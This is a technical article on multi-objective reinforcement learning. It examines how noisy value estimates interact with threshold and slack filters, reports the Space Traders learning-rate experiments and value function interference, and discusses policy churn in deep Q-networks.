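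With a slack of zero, the formula gives Φ(0), or one half. This is the strict ordering, in which the lower objectives almost never affect the choice, and noise decides which of two equal actions survives. At σ = 0.05, braking would outrank holding speed in 56% of direct comparisons. A very small slack helps little, since two equally good actions both survive only 11% of the time with δ = 0.01. The convergence result in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* accordingly assumes a tolerance greater than zero.

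### How much a mistake costs

Ding and colleagues support their warning about thresholds with a calculation. If an ordinary agent wrongly prefers an action because it overestimates the action's value by ε, it loses at most ε. With a threshold, they write, small errors can cause "arbitrarily large losses".

Their example has two actions, one worth 10 on the first objective and 5 on the second, the other worth 8.5 and 6. The first objective has a threshold of 8.8 (printed as 0.88, which both actions would pass). An action scores its value on the second objective, minus 100 if it does not exceed the threshold on the first. The first action is therefore better, with a score of 5 against −94. But if noise adds 0.5 to the second action's estimate on the first objective, that action appears to pass with 9.0, and the agent chooses it for its 6 on the second objective, scoring 99 points less than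 it would have with the first action.

Nearly all of that loss comes from the penalty of 100, which the researchers chose. On the first objective itself, the second action misses the threshold by 0.3, which is less than the error. This is true of wrongful admissions in general. A threshold filter admits an action only if Q̂ ≥ τ, and subtracting the true value Q from both sides gives

τ − Q ≤ Q̂ − Q

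The breach on the left can't exceed the error on the right. With a slack filter, two errors can combine, because the agent may overestimate the admitted action and underestimate the best one. If no error is larger than ε, the admitted action can be worse than the tolerance allows by up to 2ε. The 2ε limit also applies when an acceptable action exists but no estimate reaches the threshold, so the agent falls back on the action with the highest estimate.

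The designer has to decide how much a narrow breach matters. A large fixed penalty is appropriate if 15% is a legal limit on the risk of collision, because 15.3% may then be as bad as 30%. The same penalty exaggerates the harm if 15% is only a convenient round number.

The losses on the other objectives have no such bound. A priority order has no exchange rate between objectives, so a tiny error on the top one can forfeit any amount of a lower one. When an overestimate of 0.04 for braking removed the slow merge, the car lost one unit of speed. If the slow merge had been worth 300 units of speed, the car would have lost 298 from the same error. A weighted sum limits the loss because it converts errors in safety into speed at a fixed rate. At 20 units of speed per unit of safety, an overestimate of 0.04 for one action can reduce the combined score of the chosen action by at most 0.8. In the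 example there would be no reduction, since the slow merge would still score highest.

Wrongful admissions also do more harm than their number suggests, because the actions that should have been excluded often score highest on the lower objective. Fast manoeuvres, for example, tend to be dangerous. Whenever the fast merge is wrongly admitted, the car chooses it from the four actions, so a 21% chance of wrongful admission is also a 21% chance of a fast merge. The problem grows with the number of unacceptable actions. If there were five, each 0.04 below the threshold with independent errors, at least one would pass 70% of the time, and the agent would take the fastest of those that passed.

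These mistakes can be hard to see in an average. With the threshold filter and σ = 0.05, the car's mean collision risk per decision is about 11.4%, compared with 10% without errors, and its mean speed is 3.1 instead of 3. Wrongful exclusions make the car more cautious in some decisions, which offsets much of the extra risk it takes in others. The average risk is well below the 15% limit, yet in one decision out of five the car takes a risk of 19%. This is acceptable only if the limit applies to the average over many trips rather than to every decision.

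Breaches also add up over an episode. If the errors are independent from one junction to the next, the chance of at least one wrongly admitted merge in ten junctions is 91%. For the slack filter with exact values, Li and Czarnecki give a worst-case limit of δ/(1 − γ) on the total loss from giving up δ at every step, which is 0.8 for δ = 0.08 and γ = 0.9. Errors of up to ε in each estimate widen the effective slack to δ + 2ε. An ε of only 0.01 therefore raises the limit to 1.0, the whole range of possible safety values, so the limit no longer guarantees anything. Fixed thresholds have no such limit. Li and Czarnecki warn that a policy built from them can be arbitrarily bad even if every action passed its own test, because the safety values leave out the risks that the car will accept at later steps.

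Methods without a sharp cutoff are sensitive to errors too. El Mabsout, Abdelgawad and Mancuso (2025), in *Closing the intent-to-behavior gap via Fulfillment Priority Logic*, combine objectives with smooth averages that give more weight to whichever objective is further from fulfilment. They argue that overestimation may not slow learning much with a single objective but is critical in their method, because it can make the agent attend to the wrong objective. When they deliberately weakened the stabilizing of the learning targets for a simulated hopping robot, the average error reached 0.627 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding a training term that pulled the estimates towards returns the robot had actually collected reduced the error to 0.146. They did not measure how often the agent got its priorities wrong, so the experiment does not test whether the errors cause wrong priorities. Even an error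 of 0.146 would be larger than any margin in the driving example.

### Overestimation with ten submarine routes

Vamplew and colleagues tested how often overestimation changes a decision under three ways of combining objectives. In their task, a submarine searches for treasure, and the agent's two objectives are to maximize treasure and minimize time. Ten policies are Pareto-optimal, meaning no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on the other. The researchers treated each policy as one arm of a bandit and gave the agent its true treasure and time values, with time counted as a negative number. They then added positive errors and recorded which arm the agent chose. The agent did no learning, so the experiment shows how a given error affects a choice but doesn't measure how large the errors would be in practice.

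They compared these utility functions:

- The linear function is a weighted sum of treasure and time, with a weight on treasure between 0.17 and 0.65.
- The Chebyshev function measures how far a policy falls short of an ideal point on each objective, multiplies the two distances by their weights, and counts only the larger one. The weight on treasure ranged from 0.01 to 0.99.
- The thresholded function scores a policy by its treasure if its time value reaches a threshold between −20 and 0, and by its time value otherwise.

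For each function and each level of overestimation, they drew 1,000 random settings from these ranges, which they chose so that the true values would favour the different policies about equally often. δ, which here means the overestimation and not the slack, ranged from 0 to 5. In one version, they added δ to both objectives of every arm. In the other, they drew a separate error between 0 and δ for each arm and objective.

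They counted the wrong choices and also measured regret, the true utility lost by not choosing the best arm. Since the three functions have different scales, they divided each regret by the regret of the worst available arm, so 0 means the best choice and 1 the worst.

Uniform overestimation had no effect on the linear function because it raised all the scores equally. With the thresholded function, even the smallest amounts caused a substantial number of wrong choices, and at the highest levels almost every choice was wrong. The Chebyshev function came in between. If its weights differ, adding the same amount to both objectives shortens the two weighted distances unequally. This can change the ranking, but usually only between similar policies. The mistakes under the thresholded function were also more severe.

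One policy collects 18.5 units of treasure in 14 steps. With a threshold of −13, it is one step too slow and ranks eighth of the ten. An overestimate of 2.5 raises its time value from −14 to −11.5, so it appears to meet the threshold. It then ranks first, because it collects more treasure than any other policy that meets the threshold. Although the policy is only one step late, the regret measure scores it at its time value of −14 and the correct choice at its full treasure. This creates a sharp jump at the threshold, like the penalty of 100 in Ding and colleagues' example. The regret figures therefore depend on how heavily the designer penalizes a late arrival, but the counts of wrong choices do not.

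A short calculation shows why small errors were enough. Among these policies, a slower one always brings more treasure, so the agent should pick the slowest policy that meets the threshold. Overestimating every time value by δ makes it pick a slower one whenever the threshold is less than δ above that policy's true time value. If every move takes one unit of time, the ten time values are different whole numbers. For δ up to 1, each of the nine slower policies therefore has a separate interval of length δ where a threshold causes a wrong choice. The thresholds are spread evenly over a range of 20, so the share of wrong choices is 9δ/20, or 9% for an overestimate of 0.2. A designer who knew the policies' time values could avoid such errors by setting the threshold well above the nearest policy that should fail, but designers rarely know these values in a new environment.

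Errors that varied between arms did more damage under all three functions, even though they averaged only half of δ. The linear function now led to wrong choices too, because unequal errors can reverse the order of two scores, but it was still considerably more robust than the thresholded function. The Chebyshev function led to more wrong choices than the linear one, but to a slightly smaller loss of normalized utility when the errors were large.

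The experiment did not include a slack filter. If it had applied a slack to the time objective, uniform overestimation would have left every choice unchanged, as it did with the weighted sum, because the added amount cancels. Errors that vary between arms would not cancel in this way, so they could have changed the choices. Overestimating only the fastest route, for example, would have raised the cutoff for all the others.

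## How much of the instability in training is caused by noise?

In the submarine experiment, the researchers chose the size of the errors and added them to exact values. Ding and colleagues let the errors arise during learning, in a task so small that they could list every possible policy. They trained some agents with a constant learning rate and others with a rate that fell to zero, to reduce the noise. Noise caused almost all of the disagreement between training runs. But some of the methods choose the wrong policy even when their values are exact, so noise was not the only cause of wrong answers.

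### Delivering a shipment between two planets

The task, Space Traders, comes from *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020). The agent starts on planet A, delivers a shipment to planet B and returns to A with the payment. It chooses one of three routes for each leg, and a failure on either leg ends the episode.

| Route | Chance of success | Time from A to B | Time from B to A |
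|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 100% | 12 | 10 |
| Direct | 90% | 6 (1 if it fails) | 8 (7 if it fails) |
| Teleport | 85% | 0 | 0 |

The agent's first objective is to get home. It receives a reward of 1 if it does and 0 otherwise, so the expected reward on this objective is the probability of success. The second objective is to save time. The designer wants the fastest policy with a success probability of at least 0.88.

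There are nine policies, because each of the two legs has three possible routes. The first letter of each policy's name stands for the outward route and the second for the return.

| Policy | Chance of success | Mean time | Reaches 0.88? |
|---|---|---|---|
| II | 1.00 | 22.0 | yes |
| ID | 0.90 | 19.9 | yes |
| **DI** | **0.90** | **14.5** | **yes** |
| IT | 0.85 | 12.0 | no |
| TI | 0.85 | 8.5 | no |
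| DD | 0.81 | 12.6 | no |
| DT | 0.765 | 5.5 | no |
| TD | 0.765 | 6.7 | no |
| TT | 0.7225 | 0 | no |

DI (direct out, indirect back) is the right answer. ID (indirect out, direct back) succeeds equally often but takes 5.4 units longer, partly because a trader who fails on the way out spends no time on the return.

The requirement applies to the average over many episodes. Ding and colleagues illustrate this with a commuter, who wants a route that is good on average and can accept an occasional bad day. A patient choosing a single treatment cares only about its outcome and would need a different criterion. A single trading trip either succeeds or fails, so a success rate of 0.88 only makes sense over many trips.

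### Why exact values can still give the wrong policy

The baseline method is table-based Q-learning with a threshold on the episode's total reward, so the agent adds its running sum of expected rewards to each estimate. On planet B, this sum is 0 for the first objective regardless of the route the agent took there, because the only reward for success comes at the end. Whether an action passes the filter therefore depends only on the return leg. Teleporting, at 0.85, falls below the threshold. The direct route passes at 0.90 and is faster than the indirect one, so the agent always returns directly.

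On planet A, this leaves only ID, DD and TD, of which only ID reaches 0.88. The agent settles on ID, although DI is faster and equally safe.

The agent goes wrong because the best return route depends on the risk it took on the way out. If it flew out directly, a tenth of trips never reached planet B, so the return leg must succeed with probability 0.88/0.90, or about 0.98, to keep the overall success rate at 0.88. Only the indirect route is that safe. But the values on planet B contain no information about the trips that failed before reaching it.

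### Letting the learning rate fall

Ding and colleagues ran every condition 20 times, with 20,000 episodes in each run. The learning rate either stayed at 0.01 or fell linearly from 0.01 to zero. They recorded the greedy policy after each episode and plotted it in a policy chart. They counted a run as correct if it ended with the right greedy policy.

With the constant rate, the baseline finished on ID in 13 of 20 runs, II in four, IT in two and DI in one. With the falling rate, it finished on ID in all 20. Reducing the noise lowered the number of correct runs from one to zero, because the one run that finished on DI, the correct policy, had reached it by accident. Noise explains why seven runs ended somewhere other than ID, including the two that ended on IT, which has a success rate of only 0.85, but it does not explain why the method misses DI.

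The policy charts show the same difference within a run. With the constant rate, the greedy policy kept changing until the end of training and at times failed the requirement. In a run with the falling rate, the policy stopped changing after about 15,000 episodes.

The estimates must have become more accurate as the rate fell, because all 20 runs settled on the policy that exact values would select. A falling rate could also have produced this stability just by freezing whatever policy the agent preferred at the time, but then different runs would have settled on different policies.

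### Two attempts to repair the choice on planet B

The researchers first changed the rewards so that a failure on either leg gives −1 on the first objective. A success rate of p then has an expected reward of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so the threshold of 0.88 becomes 0.76.

After a direct outward flight, the agent now arrives on planet B with an expected reward of −0.1. A direct return would add 0.8, for a total of 0.7, which fails the filter. An indirect return would add 1, for a total of 0.9, which passes. The agent can therefore find DI, and it did so in all 20 runs with the falling learning rate but in only ten with the constant rate. Of the other ten runs, five ended on ID, two on TI, and one each on II, IT and DD.

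This fix depends on the layout of the task. The researchers added an extra stop after the direct outward route, which delayed the penalty for failure. By their account, the running sum was back at zero when the agent reached planet B. All 20 runs with the falling rate then ended on ID. With the constant rate, 14 runs ended on ID and none on DI.

Their second attempt, called MOSS (multi-objective stochastic state Q-learning), gives the agent statistics about whole episodes. It estimates how often it reaches each state, p(s), and the average return of the episodes that miss that state, E. It then scores each action a by

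U(a) = p(s) · [ P(s) + Q̂(s, a) ] + (1 − p(s)) · E

where P(s) is the average reward it has collected by the time it reaches s. After a direct outward flight, p(B) is 0.9, and the trips that miss B have a success rate of 0. A direct return scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and fails, while an indirect return scores 0.9 and passes. MOSS ended on DI in 15 of 20 runs with the constant rate and in all 20 with the falling rate. The five failures were three runs on IT and two on TI.

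To check whether this worked in general, Ding and colleagues swapped the time penalties of the two legs, which makes ID the right answer. MOSS did not find ID in any run, with either learning rate. With the falling rate it chose DI every time, just as before. Exploration causes this failure, because an agent that tries risky outward routes during training reaches planet B in fewer than 98% of episodes, even if its greedy policy always gets there. A direct return then scores below 0.88, so the agent always returns indirectly. That is the correct choice in the original task, so the perfect score there was partly luck.

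Ding (2022), in *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making*, also tested a version that collects these statistics in a separate phase, in which the agent follows its greedy policy without exploring. This version is the only method for which the falling rate made almost no difference. With the constant rate, 13 runs were on DI, six on ID and one on II. With the falling rate, 13 were on DI and seven on ID. Ding suggests that the separate phase already removes some of the noise, but that the agent easily gets trapped in a poor policy.

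Such a trap can arise under the scoring formula because each policy generates statistics that support it. If the agent currently flies out indirectly, it always reaches planet B, so a direct return passes the filter and ID looks right. If it flies out directly, it reaches B in 90% of episodes, so a direct return fails the filter and DI looks right. In the task with exchanged times, the constant rate gave nearly the same split, with 14 runs on DI and six on ID, although the correct policy had changed. A lower learning rate can't correct this kind of error, because the estimates are accurate for the policy the agent is following.

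### Choosing a whole policy at once

In the last experiment the agent picked one of the nine policies at the start of each episode and followed it to the end, so it made no separate choice on planet B. It learned a pair of values for each policy, which should approach the chance of success and the mean time in the table above, and applied the threshold filter to the learned values.

This method gives the cleanest test of noise, because every value belongs to a fixed sequence of actions and exact values would always lead to the right policy. As Ding and colleagues argue, only errors in the estimates can then make the agent choose wrongly, and in a table-based method those errors come from the random outcomes of the trips. In the other methods, a wrong result can come from the way the agent chooses on planet B, and an error there also changes what the agent learns about planet A.

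With the constant learning rate, the agent chose correctly in 14 of 20 runs on the original task, 13 of 20 on the task with exchanged times and 10 of 20 on the task with the extra stop, or 37 of 60 in total. With the falling rate, it chose correctly in 20, 19 and 20 runs, or 59 of 60 in total.

The 23 wrong runs under the constant rate include both kinds of filtering mistake. Fourteen ended on IT or TI, which are fast but succeed only 85% of the time, so the filter had wrongly admitted them. The other nine ended on a policy that meets the requirement but is slower than the best one, so the filter had wrongly excluded the best one.

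The next table compares all the methods. The last two columns measure consistency as the size of the largest group of runs that ended on the same policy, right or wrong.

| Method | Task | Correct, constant rate | Correct, falling rate | Largest group, constant rate | Largest group, falling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | original | 1 | 0 | 13 | 20 |
| Redesigned reward | original | 10 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
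| Redesigned reward | extra stop | 0 | 0 | 14 | 20 |
| MOSS | original | 15 | 20 | 15 | 20 |
| MOSS | exchanged times | 0 | 0 | 15 | 20 |
| MOSS with separate phase | original | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Whole policies | original | 14 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| Whole policies | exchanged times | 13 | 19 | 13 | 19 |
| Whole policies | extra stop | 10 | 20 | 10 | 20 |

Excluding the version of MOSS with a separate phase, 104 of 160 runs belonged to the largest group under the constant rate, compared with 159 of 160 under the falling rate. Noise therefore accounts for nearly all the inconsistency in these eight conditions. Whether the consistent answer is also correct depends on the method.

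Choosing whole policies is useful as a test but not as a general remedy, because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. Three actions in ten states give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 policies. Ding and colleagues suggest an agent might commit to a plan only while outcomes are random and choose again in states where the next step is certain. Space Traders has no such states, so they could not try this. They also mention K-learning, whose values depend on the whole path so far. It finds the right policy in most runs, but its table also grows exponentially.

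### Is ordinary noise large enough to explain the failures?

The variance formula for a constant learning rate allows a rough check. For a policy with success probability p, a single return has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). With α = 0.01, an estimate's long-run standard deviation is 0.071 times that. If the errors are roughly Gaussian, the chance that an estimate lies on the wrong side of 0.88 is as follows.

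| True success rate | Policies | Standard deviation of the estimate | Chance of a wrong judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | DI, ID | 0.021 | 17% (fails when it should pass) |
| 0.85 | IT, TI | 0.025 | 12% (passes when it should fail) |
| 0.81 | DD | 0.028 | 0.6% (passes when it should fail) |

These approximate figures assume that the agent has tried each policy several hundred times and that each update moves the estimate towards the return of the whole trip. The second assumption nearly holds because the researchers used a form of Q-learning that passes 95% of each later correction back to the first step.

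A few unlucky trips are enough to cause a mistake. Each failure lowers an estimate by 1% of its value, so three in a row take DI from 0.90 to 0.873, below the threshold of 0.88. Each success closes only 1% of the gap between the estimate and 1, so the agent then needs six successful trips to bring DI back above the threshold.

If the errors of different policies are also independent, we can calculate how often each policy should be chosen. The agent chooses the fastest policy that appears to pass. It chooses DI only if TI, IT and DD all appear to fail and DI appears to pass, which has a probability of 0.88 × 0.88 × 0.994 × 0.83, or about 64%.

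| Final policy | Expected in 20 runs | Observed in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| DI | 12.8 | 14 |
| TI | 2.4 | 2 |
| ID | 2.2 | 2 |
| IT | 2.1 | 1 |
| II | 0.5 | 1 |
| DD | 0.1 | 0 |

The match is close. The same calculation predicts about 38 correct runs across the three tasks, and the researchers counted 37. Random outcomes and a constant learning rate of 0.01 are enough to explain the failures. Errors in the time estimates contributed almost nothing, because the times for DI and ID differ by 5.4 units and the noise in the estimates is only about 0.3.

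The policy charts are also consistent with this explanation. The greedy policy was DI most of the time but often switched to others, including some that fail the requirement. In one run, DD briefly became the greedy policy just before episode 10,000 and again around episode 18,000, after unusually many successes. An estimate that is too high less than 1% of the time should produce occasional short spells like these. Because the greedy policy keeps changing in a run with a constant rate, the final policy depends on when training stops, and longer training would not have made it more reliable.

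The same calculation predicts that about 2.4 of the baseline's 20 runs on planet B should end with a teleport home, 14.6 with a direct return and 3.1 with an indirect one. The observed numbers were 2, 13 and 5.

### Why a falling rate works better than a small one

Ding remarks that a learning rate of 0.01 is already quite small for a table-based problem, but still too large for the agent to settle. A constant rate of 0.001 would cut the chance of misjudging DI from 17% to about 0.1% once the estimates had reached their final level, but they would take too long to reach it. If the agent divided 20,000 episodes evenly among the nine policies, each would get a little over 2,000. After 2,000 updates at that rate, an estimate that started at zero would still be about 0.12 too low, so even a policy with a true success rate of 0.90 would appear to fail.

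A falling learning rate allows large corrections early and averages over many trips later. By the same kind of approximation, 2,000 updates with a rate that falls from 0.01 to zero leave a standard deviation of about 0.009 in the estimate for DI. The agent would then misjudge DI about 2% of the time. Some error remains because training stops before the averaging is complete, which may be why one of the 60 runs with a falling rate still ended on the wrong policy.

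The schedule has drawbacks outside this experiment. The designer must decide in advance how long training will last, and an agent whose learning rate has reached zero cannot adapt if conditions change. For example, if pirates made the direct route more dangerous after episode 20,000, the agent would keep using its old estimate. A constant rate would let it adapt, but the fluctuations described above would remain.

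The evidence also comes from one tiny task and its variants, with 20 runs per condition. If 14 of 20 runs are correct, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 88%, and a method that fails one time in ten could still get all 20 right. The difference between the learning rates is convincing mainly because it recurs across many conditions.

All the experiments used a threshold filter. In the whole-policy test, II always succeeds, so its estimate settles at 1. A slack filter with δ = 0.12 would therefore have settled at a cutoff of 0.88 and behaved the same way. This means the task cannot test how a slack filter behaves when the best action's estimate is noisy and the cutoff moves with it.

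The researchers also did not test neural networks. They expect the problem to be worse with them, because approximation adds its own errors, which a falling learning rate would not remove.

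## How does a changing choice in one state spoil the values of earlier states?

In Space Traders, the values the agent learned on planet A depended on the return route it preferred on planet B. Every task with more than one step has this kind of dependence, because the learning target for an action contains the value of whatever the agent would choose next. If the later choice keeps changing, the disturbance can travel backwards:

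1. Two actions in a later state rank almost equally, and a small update reverses their order.
2. The target for the action that leads to this state now contains the value of the other action.
3. The earlier action's estimate moves towards the new target.
4. If it moves far enough, the earlier choice flips as well. This changes the targets one step further back, and also changes which states the agent visits and which estimates it can correct.

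With a single objective, a changing choice in one state does little harm to the values of earlier states. The agent switches between two actions when their values are equal, so the target for the earlier state hardly changes. With several objectives, two actions can rank equally and still yield very different rewards. When the agent switches between them, the target jumps from one set of rewards to the other, and the earlier state's estimate becomes an average that neither action gives. Vamplew and colleagues call this value function interference.

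### A three-state example

Their example has three states, no randomness and three objectives. In state A, action a₁ leads to state B and a₂ leads to state C. The agent then chooses a₁ or a₂ again, receives its rewards, and the episode ends. The utility of a reward vector is twice the first reward minus the product of the other two.

| Choice in A | Next choice | Rewards | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
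| a₁ (to B) | a₁ | (7, −1, −5) | 14 − 5 = 9 |
| a₁ (to B) | a₂ | (7, −5, −1) | 14 − 5 = 9 |
| a₂ (to C) | a₁ | (8, −3, −3) | 16 − 9 = 7 |
| a₂ (to C) | a₂ | (0, −5, −5) | 0 − 25 = −25 |

The agent should go to B, where both actions are equally good. If it breaks the tie at random, its estimate for going to B approaches the average of the two outcomes, (7, −3, −3), which has a utility of only 14 − 9 = 5. Going to C appears to be worth 7, so the agent goes there and loses 2 units of utility, even if its estimates in B and C are exact.

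A weighted sum of the objectives would not cause this mistake, because if two reward vectors have the same weighted sum, every mixture of them has that sum too.

The size of the error depends on the mixture. If the estimate gives weight w to the first outcome in B and 1 − w to the second, its utility is

9 − 16w(1 − w)

The utility is below 7 when w lies between about 0.15 and 0.85. Suppose the estimate starts at the first outcome (w = 1) and the agent then chooses the other action in B once. With α = 0.1, w falls to 0.9 and the utility to 7.56, so the agent still prefers B. A second such update lowers the utility to 6.54, and the agent switches to C. With α = 0.5, the first update already lowers the utility to 5, so the agent switches after one update. With α = 0.9, the estimate jumps almost all the way to the second outcome, and its utility is again 7.56.

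### Random and fixed tie-breaking

Vamplew and colleagues tested three table-based agents on this task. One broke ties at random, one in favor of the lower-numbered action, and one in favor of the higher-numbered action. They varied the learning rate and the initial exploration rate, which fell linearly to zero. They ran 100 trials of 500 episodes for each setting and recorded the greedy policy at the end.

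With random tie-breaking, the great majority of trials ended on the wrong policy over much of the tested range. Intermediate learning rates did worst, as the calculation suggests. More exploration caused failures over a wider range of learning rates. The advantage of a low rate would probably shrink with longer training, because repeated random choices would gradually bring the estimate close to the midpoint of the two outcomes.

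Breaking ties by choosing the lower-numbered action gave 1,493 fewer wrong outcomes than breaking them randomly, a reduction equal to almost 30% of all trials. But this rule also favours a₁, the correct action in state A. Choosing the higher-numbered action favours the wrong action there, yet it still gave 1,385 fewer wrong outcomes than random tie-breaking. The researchers therefore attribute only the difference of 108 between the two rules to the bias towards a₁, and more than 90% of the improvement to removing the randomness.

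Even with a fixed rule for breaking ties, most or all trials still failed at some settings. The researchers suspected that the greedy action in B was changing for another reason. To encourage exploration, they had started every estimate at (12, 0, 0), which has a utility of 24. Each try lowers an action's estimate towards its true value, so the action tried less often looks better. The agent therefore alternates between the two actions, and the tie-breaking rule rarely applies.

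To test this, they lowered the first reward of a₂ in B by 0.0001, which reduced its utility by 0.0002. Almost all trials at every setting then ended on the best policy, even with random tie-breaking, and a larger reduction made all trials succeed. The agents also went to C less often during training, although the change had not affected the advantage of the best policy over C. This supports the explanation that the mixed estimate had been causing them to go there.

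So small a gap was enough because the overestimates shrink as the agent keeps trying the actions. By a rough calculation, at α = 0.1, the utility estimate of an action in B is about 20 × 0.9ⁿ too high after n tries, once n is large. For the slightly worse action, this excess falls below 0.0002 after about 110 tries, and the agent then settles on the other action. If the two actions were exactly tied, the agent would keep alternating between them for all 500 episodes.

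A random environment can produce the same misleading average, and no tie-breaking rule helps there. In another experiment, one action gave the reward vector (7, −1, −5) or (7, −5, −1) with equal probability, and the alternative always gave (8, −3, −3). If the designer cares about the utility of each episode, the random action is worth 9 every time. The agent learned the action's average reward vector, scored it at 5, and chose the alternative in all but one of the trials with learning rates up to 0.7. The researchers suggest learning the distribution of the reward vectors instead, so that the agent can calculate the utility of each outcome before averaging.

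### When a threshold filter has the same problem

The utility in these experiments is non-linear but has no threshold. With a threshold filter, averaging tied outcomes is usually harmless. Two actions that pass the safety filter tie if they have the same speed value, and their average also passes and has that speed. Two actions that fail the filter tie if they have the same safety value, and their average has that safety value too.

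An exception can arise when the earlier step adds a risk of its own. Suppose two equally fast manoeuvres at a junction have safety values of −0.05 and −0.14, both above the threshold of −0.15. The road to the junction adds −0.03, so its value is −0.08 if the car then takes the safer manoeuvre, which is acceptable, and −0.17 if it takes the riskier one, which is not. If the car breaks the tie at random, the road's average value is −0.125, so the road passes the filter even though the car takes the riskier manoeuvre half the time. Breaking ties in speed by choosing the safer action avoids this.

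The more common danger is that an action's safety estimate keeps crossing the threshold. At a junction, for example, the car can hold its speed (safety −0.06, speed 2) or merge slowly (safety −0.10, speed 3). At the noise level used earlier, σ = 0.05, the filter wrongly excludes the slow merge 16% of the time. Ignoring other errors and discounting, the speed target for the road to this junction is 3 in 84% of updates and 2 in the rest, an average of 2.84. A detour with a speed value of 2.9 then looks better, although the true value of going to the junction is 3.

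Wrongly admitting an action raises the earlier state's estimate instead. If the junction offers a slow merge worth 3 and a fast merge worth 4, and the filter wrongly admits the fast merge 21% of the time, the average speed target is 0.79 × 3 + 0.21 × 4 = 3.21. The junction now looks better than a detour worth 3.1, although no permitted action at the junction is worth more than 3.

If the filter is wrong in a share p of updates, and each mistake changes the lower objective's value by g, the earlier state's estimate is off by p · g on average. The agent chooses wrongly in the earlier state when this error is larger than the true difference in value between the action and its rival. Since g can be any size, even rare mistakes at the threshold can matter. In tabular Q-learning, a falling learning rate reduces p towards zero unless an action's true value lies exactly on the threshold. The slack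 filter can cause the same jumps, and with this filter an error in the best action's estimate can also trigger them.

The type of learning target determines which estimates jump. With Gábor and colleagues' restricted maximum, the safety target does not depend on the admissible set, so only the speed estimates jump. If every objective uses the value of the action the agent finally selects, the safety target in the first junction example also switches between −0.10 and −0.06, which makes the safety filter in the earlier state less steady too.

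### Policy churn in deep networks

Because a neural network shares its parameters between states, an update can change the preferred action in states that were not used in it. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how often this happens in agents with a single objective. Across 15 Atari games, one update changed the greedy action in an average of about 9% of states for a double deep Q-network and about 6% for R2D2, a larger agent with a recurrent network. The median guess among more than 50 practitioners they surveyed was that it takes 1,000 updates for 10% of greedy actions to change, but the true figure is about one.

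Churn remained at around 5% per update late in training, after scores had stopped improving. Over the ten million updates of a typical run, the agent would change its greedy action in each state about a million times.

To look for the cause of churn, the researchers took trained agents and either held the data they learned from fixed or replaced the usual targets with returns the agents had collected. Churn stayed high in both cases. It fell sharply only when they replaced the deep network with a linear approximation. They conclude that churn probably needs both noisy updates and a network in which each update can affect every state.

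With one objective, many of these changes do no harm. In the small game Catch, where the researchers could calculate exact values, most churn after convergence occurred in states where the choice made no difference, such as when the ball was still high above the paddle. Lowering the learning rate from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ over 10,000 steps reduced the churn. On Atari, churn helped the agents explore. Many learned well without random actions, but their performance often collapsed when they also acted on an older copy of the network, which removed most of the churn from their behavior.

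Equally safe actions can differ greatly in speed, so a change of choice that would be harmless for an agent with safety as its only objective can alter a prioritized agent's speed targets for earlier states. Vamplew and colleagues therefore suggest that multi-objective deep Q-networks may be especially prone to interference, but their experiments stored values only in tables.

Deep Q-networks usually calculate their targets from an older copy of the network, which keeps the values steady between refreshes. In the double version, the current network selects the next action and the copy evaluates it. The selected action can therefore change after every update, even while the copy stays fixed, as it did for 7,500 updates at a time in Schaul and colleagues' agent.

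### Chattering without noise

A function approximator can also make the policy oscillate even without noise. Young and Sutton (2020), in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*, give an example in which an agent goes left or right and then passes through two more states. The approximator has to assign the same value to certain pairs of states.

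| State | True value | Shares its estimate with |
|---|---|---|
| First on the left | 0 | second on the right |
| Second on the left | 1 | first on the right |
| First on the right | 2 | second on the left |
| Second on the right | 3 | first on the left |

Going right is better, with a value of 2 compared to 0 for going left. While the agent goes left, it learns the correct values 0 and 1 for the states it visits. The first state on the right then also gets an estimate of 1, which looks better than 0, so the agent switches to going right. There it learns the correct values 2 and 3, but the first state on the left now gets an estimate of 3, so the agent switches back and the cycle repeats forever.

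Gordon's *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region* proves that such oscillation is the worst that can happen to the weights of a linear approximator under SARSA, a method similar to Q-learning whose target uses the action the agent actually takes next. Each policy moves the weights towards its own fixed point. When the policy changes, the fixed point changes too, but all these points lie within a bounded region, so the weights cannot grow without limit. The proof assumes a learning rate that decays in the standard way, so decay alone does not guarantee that the weights settle. Gordon notes that the bound is too loose to show that the learned values are useful.

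*Does DQN Learn?* (2022) quotes an open problem about what can be guaranteed for SARSA's solution when it chatters near a good policy. Young and Sutton show that a closely related method, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, offers no general guarantee. By rearranging the rewards in their example, they made the method settle on the worse policy from any starting point.

Schaul and colleagues doubt that this kind of oscillation explains the churn in their agents. The oscillation arises when the approximator cannot represent the values accurately, and their networks should have had enough capacity to do so. Deeper networks also churned more, although their extra capacity should have reduced the oscillation.

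Smoother policy changes can prevent chattering. *Finite-Sample Analysis for SARSA with Linear Function Approximation* (2019) explains that a slight change in the values can greatly change the agent's behavior, which leads to completely different value estimates. SARSA converges if the policy changes only gradually as the values change. A hard filter breaks this condition because a slight change in value at its cutoff can add or remove an action.

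### Methods for reducing churn

A direct approach is to penalize unwanted changes in the estimates. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, describe a feedback loop in which changes in values and changes in policy distort later updates and add to each other. Their method, CHAIN, draws a second batch of stored experience at each update and adds a penalty to the training loss:

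loss = ordinary loss + λ · average of [ Q̂(s, a) − previous Q̂(s, a) ]²

The average covers the second batch, and "previous" refers to the network before the last update. In Breakout, the penalty greatly reduced changes in both the values and the greedy actions of a double deep Q-network. Scores also improved on simplified Atari games. Results were less consistent for agents with a separate policy network, and steadying their values alone brought only slight gains in simulated robot control. A designer could add the penalty to each objective's estimates in a prioritized agent, but it would slow the correction of errors as well as the changes caused by noise.

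The same approach may help an agent that faces a sequence of tasks. In *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn*, Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) found that churn grows as a network loses its ability to learn new tasks, and that reducing churn helps preserve this ability.

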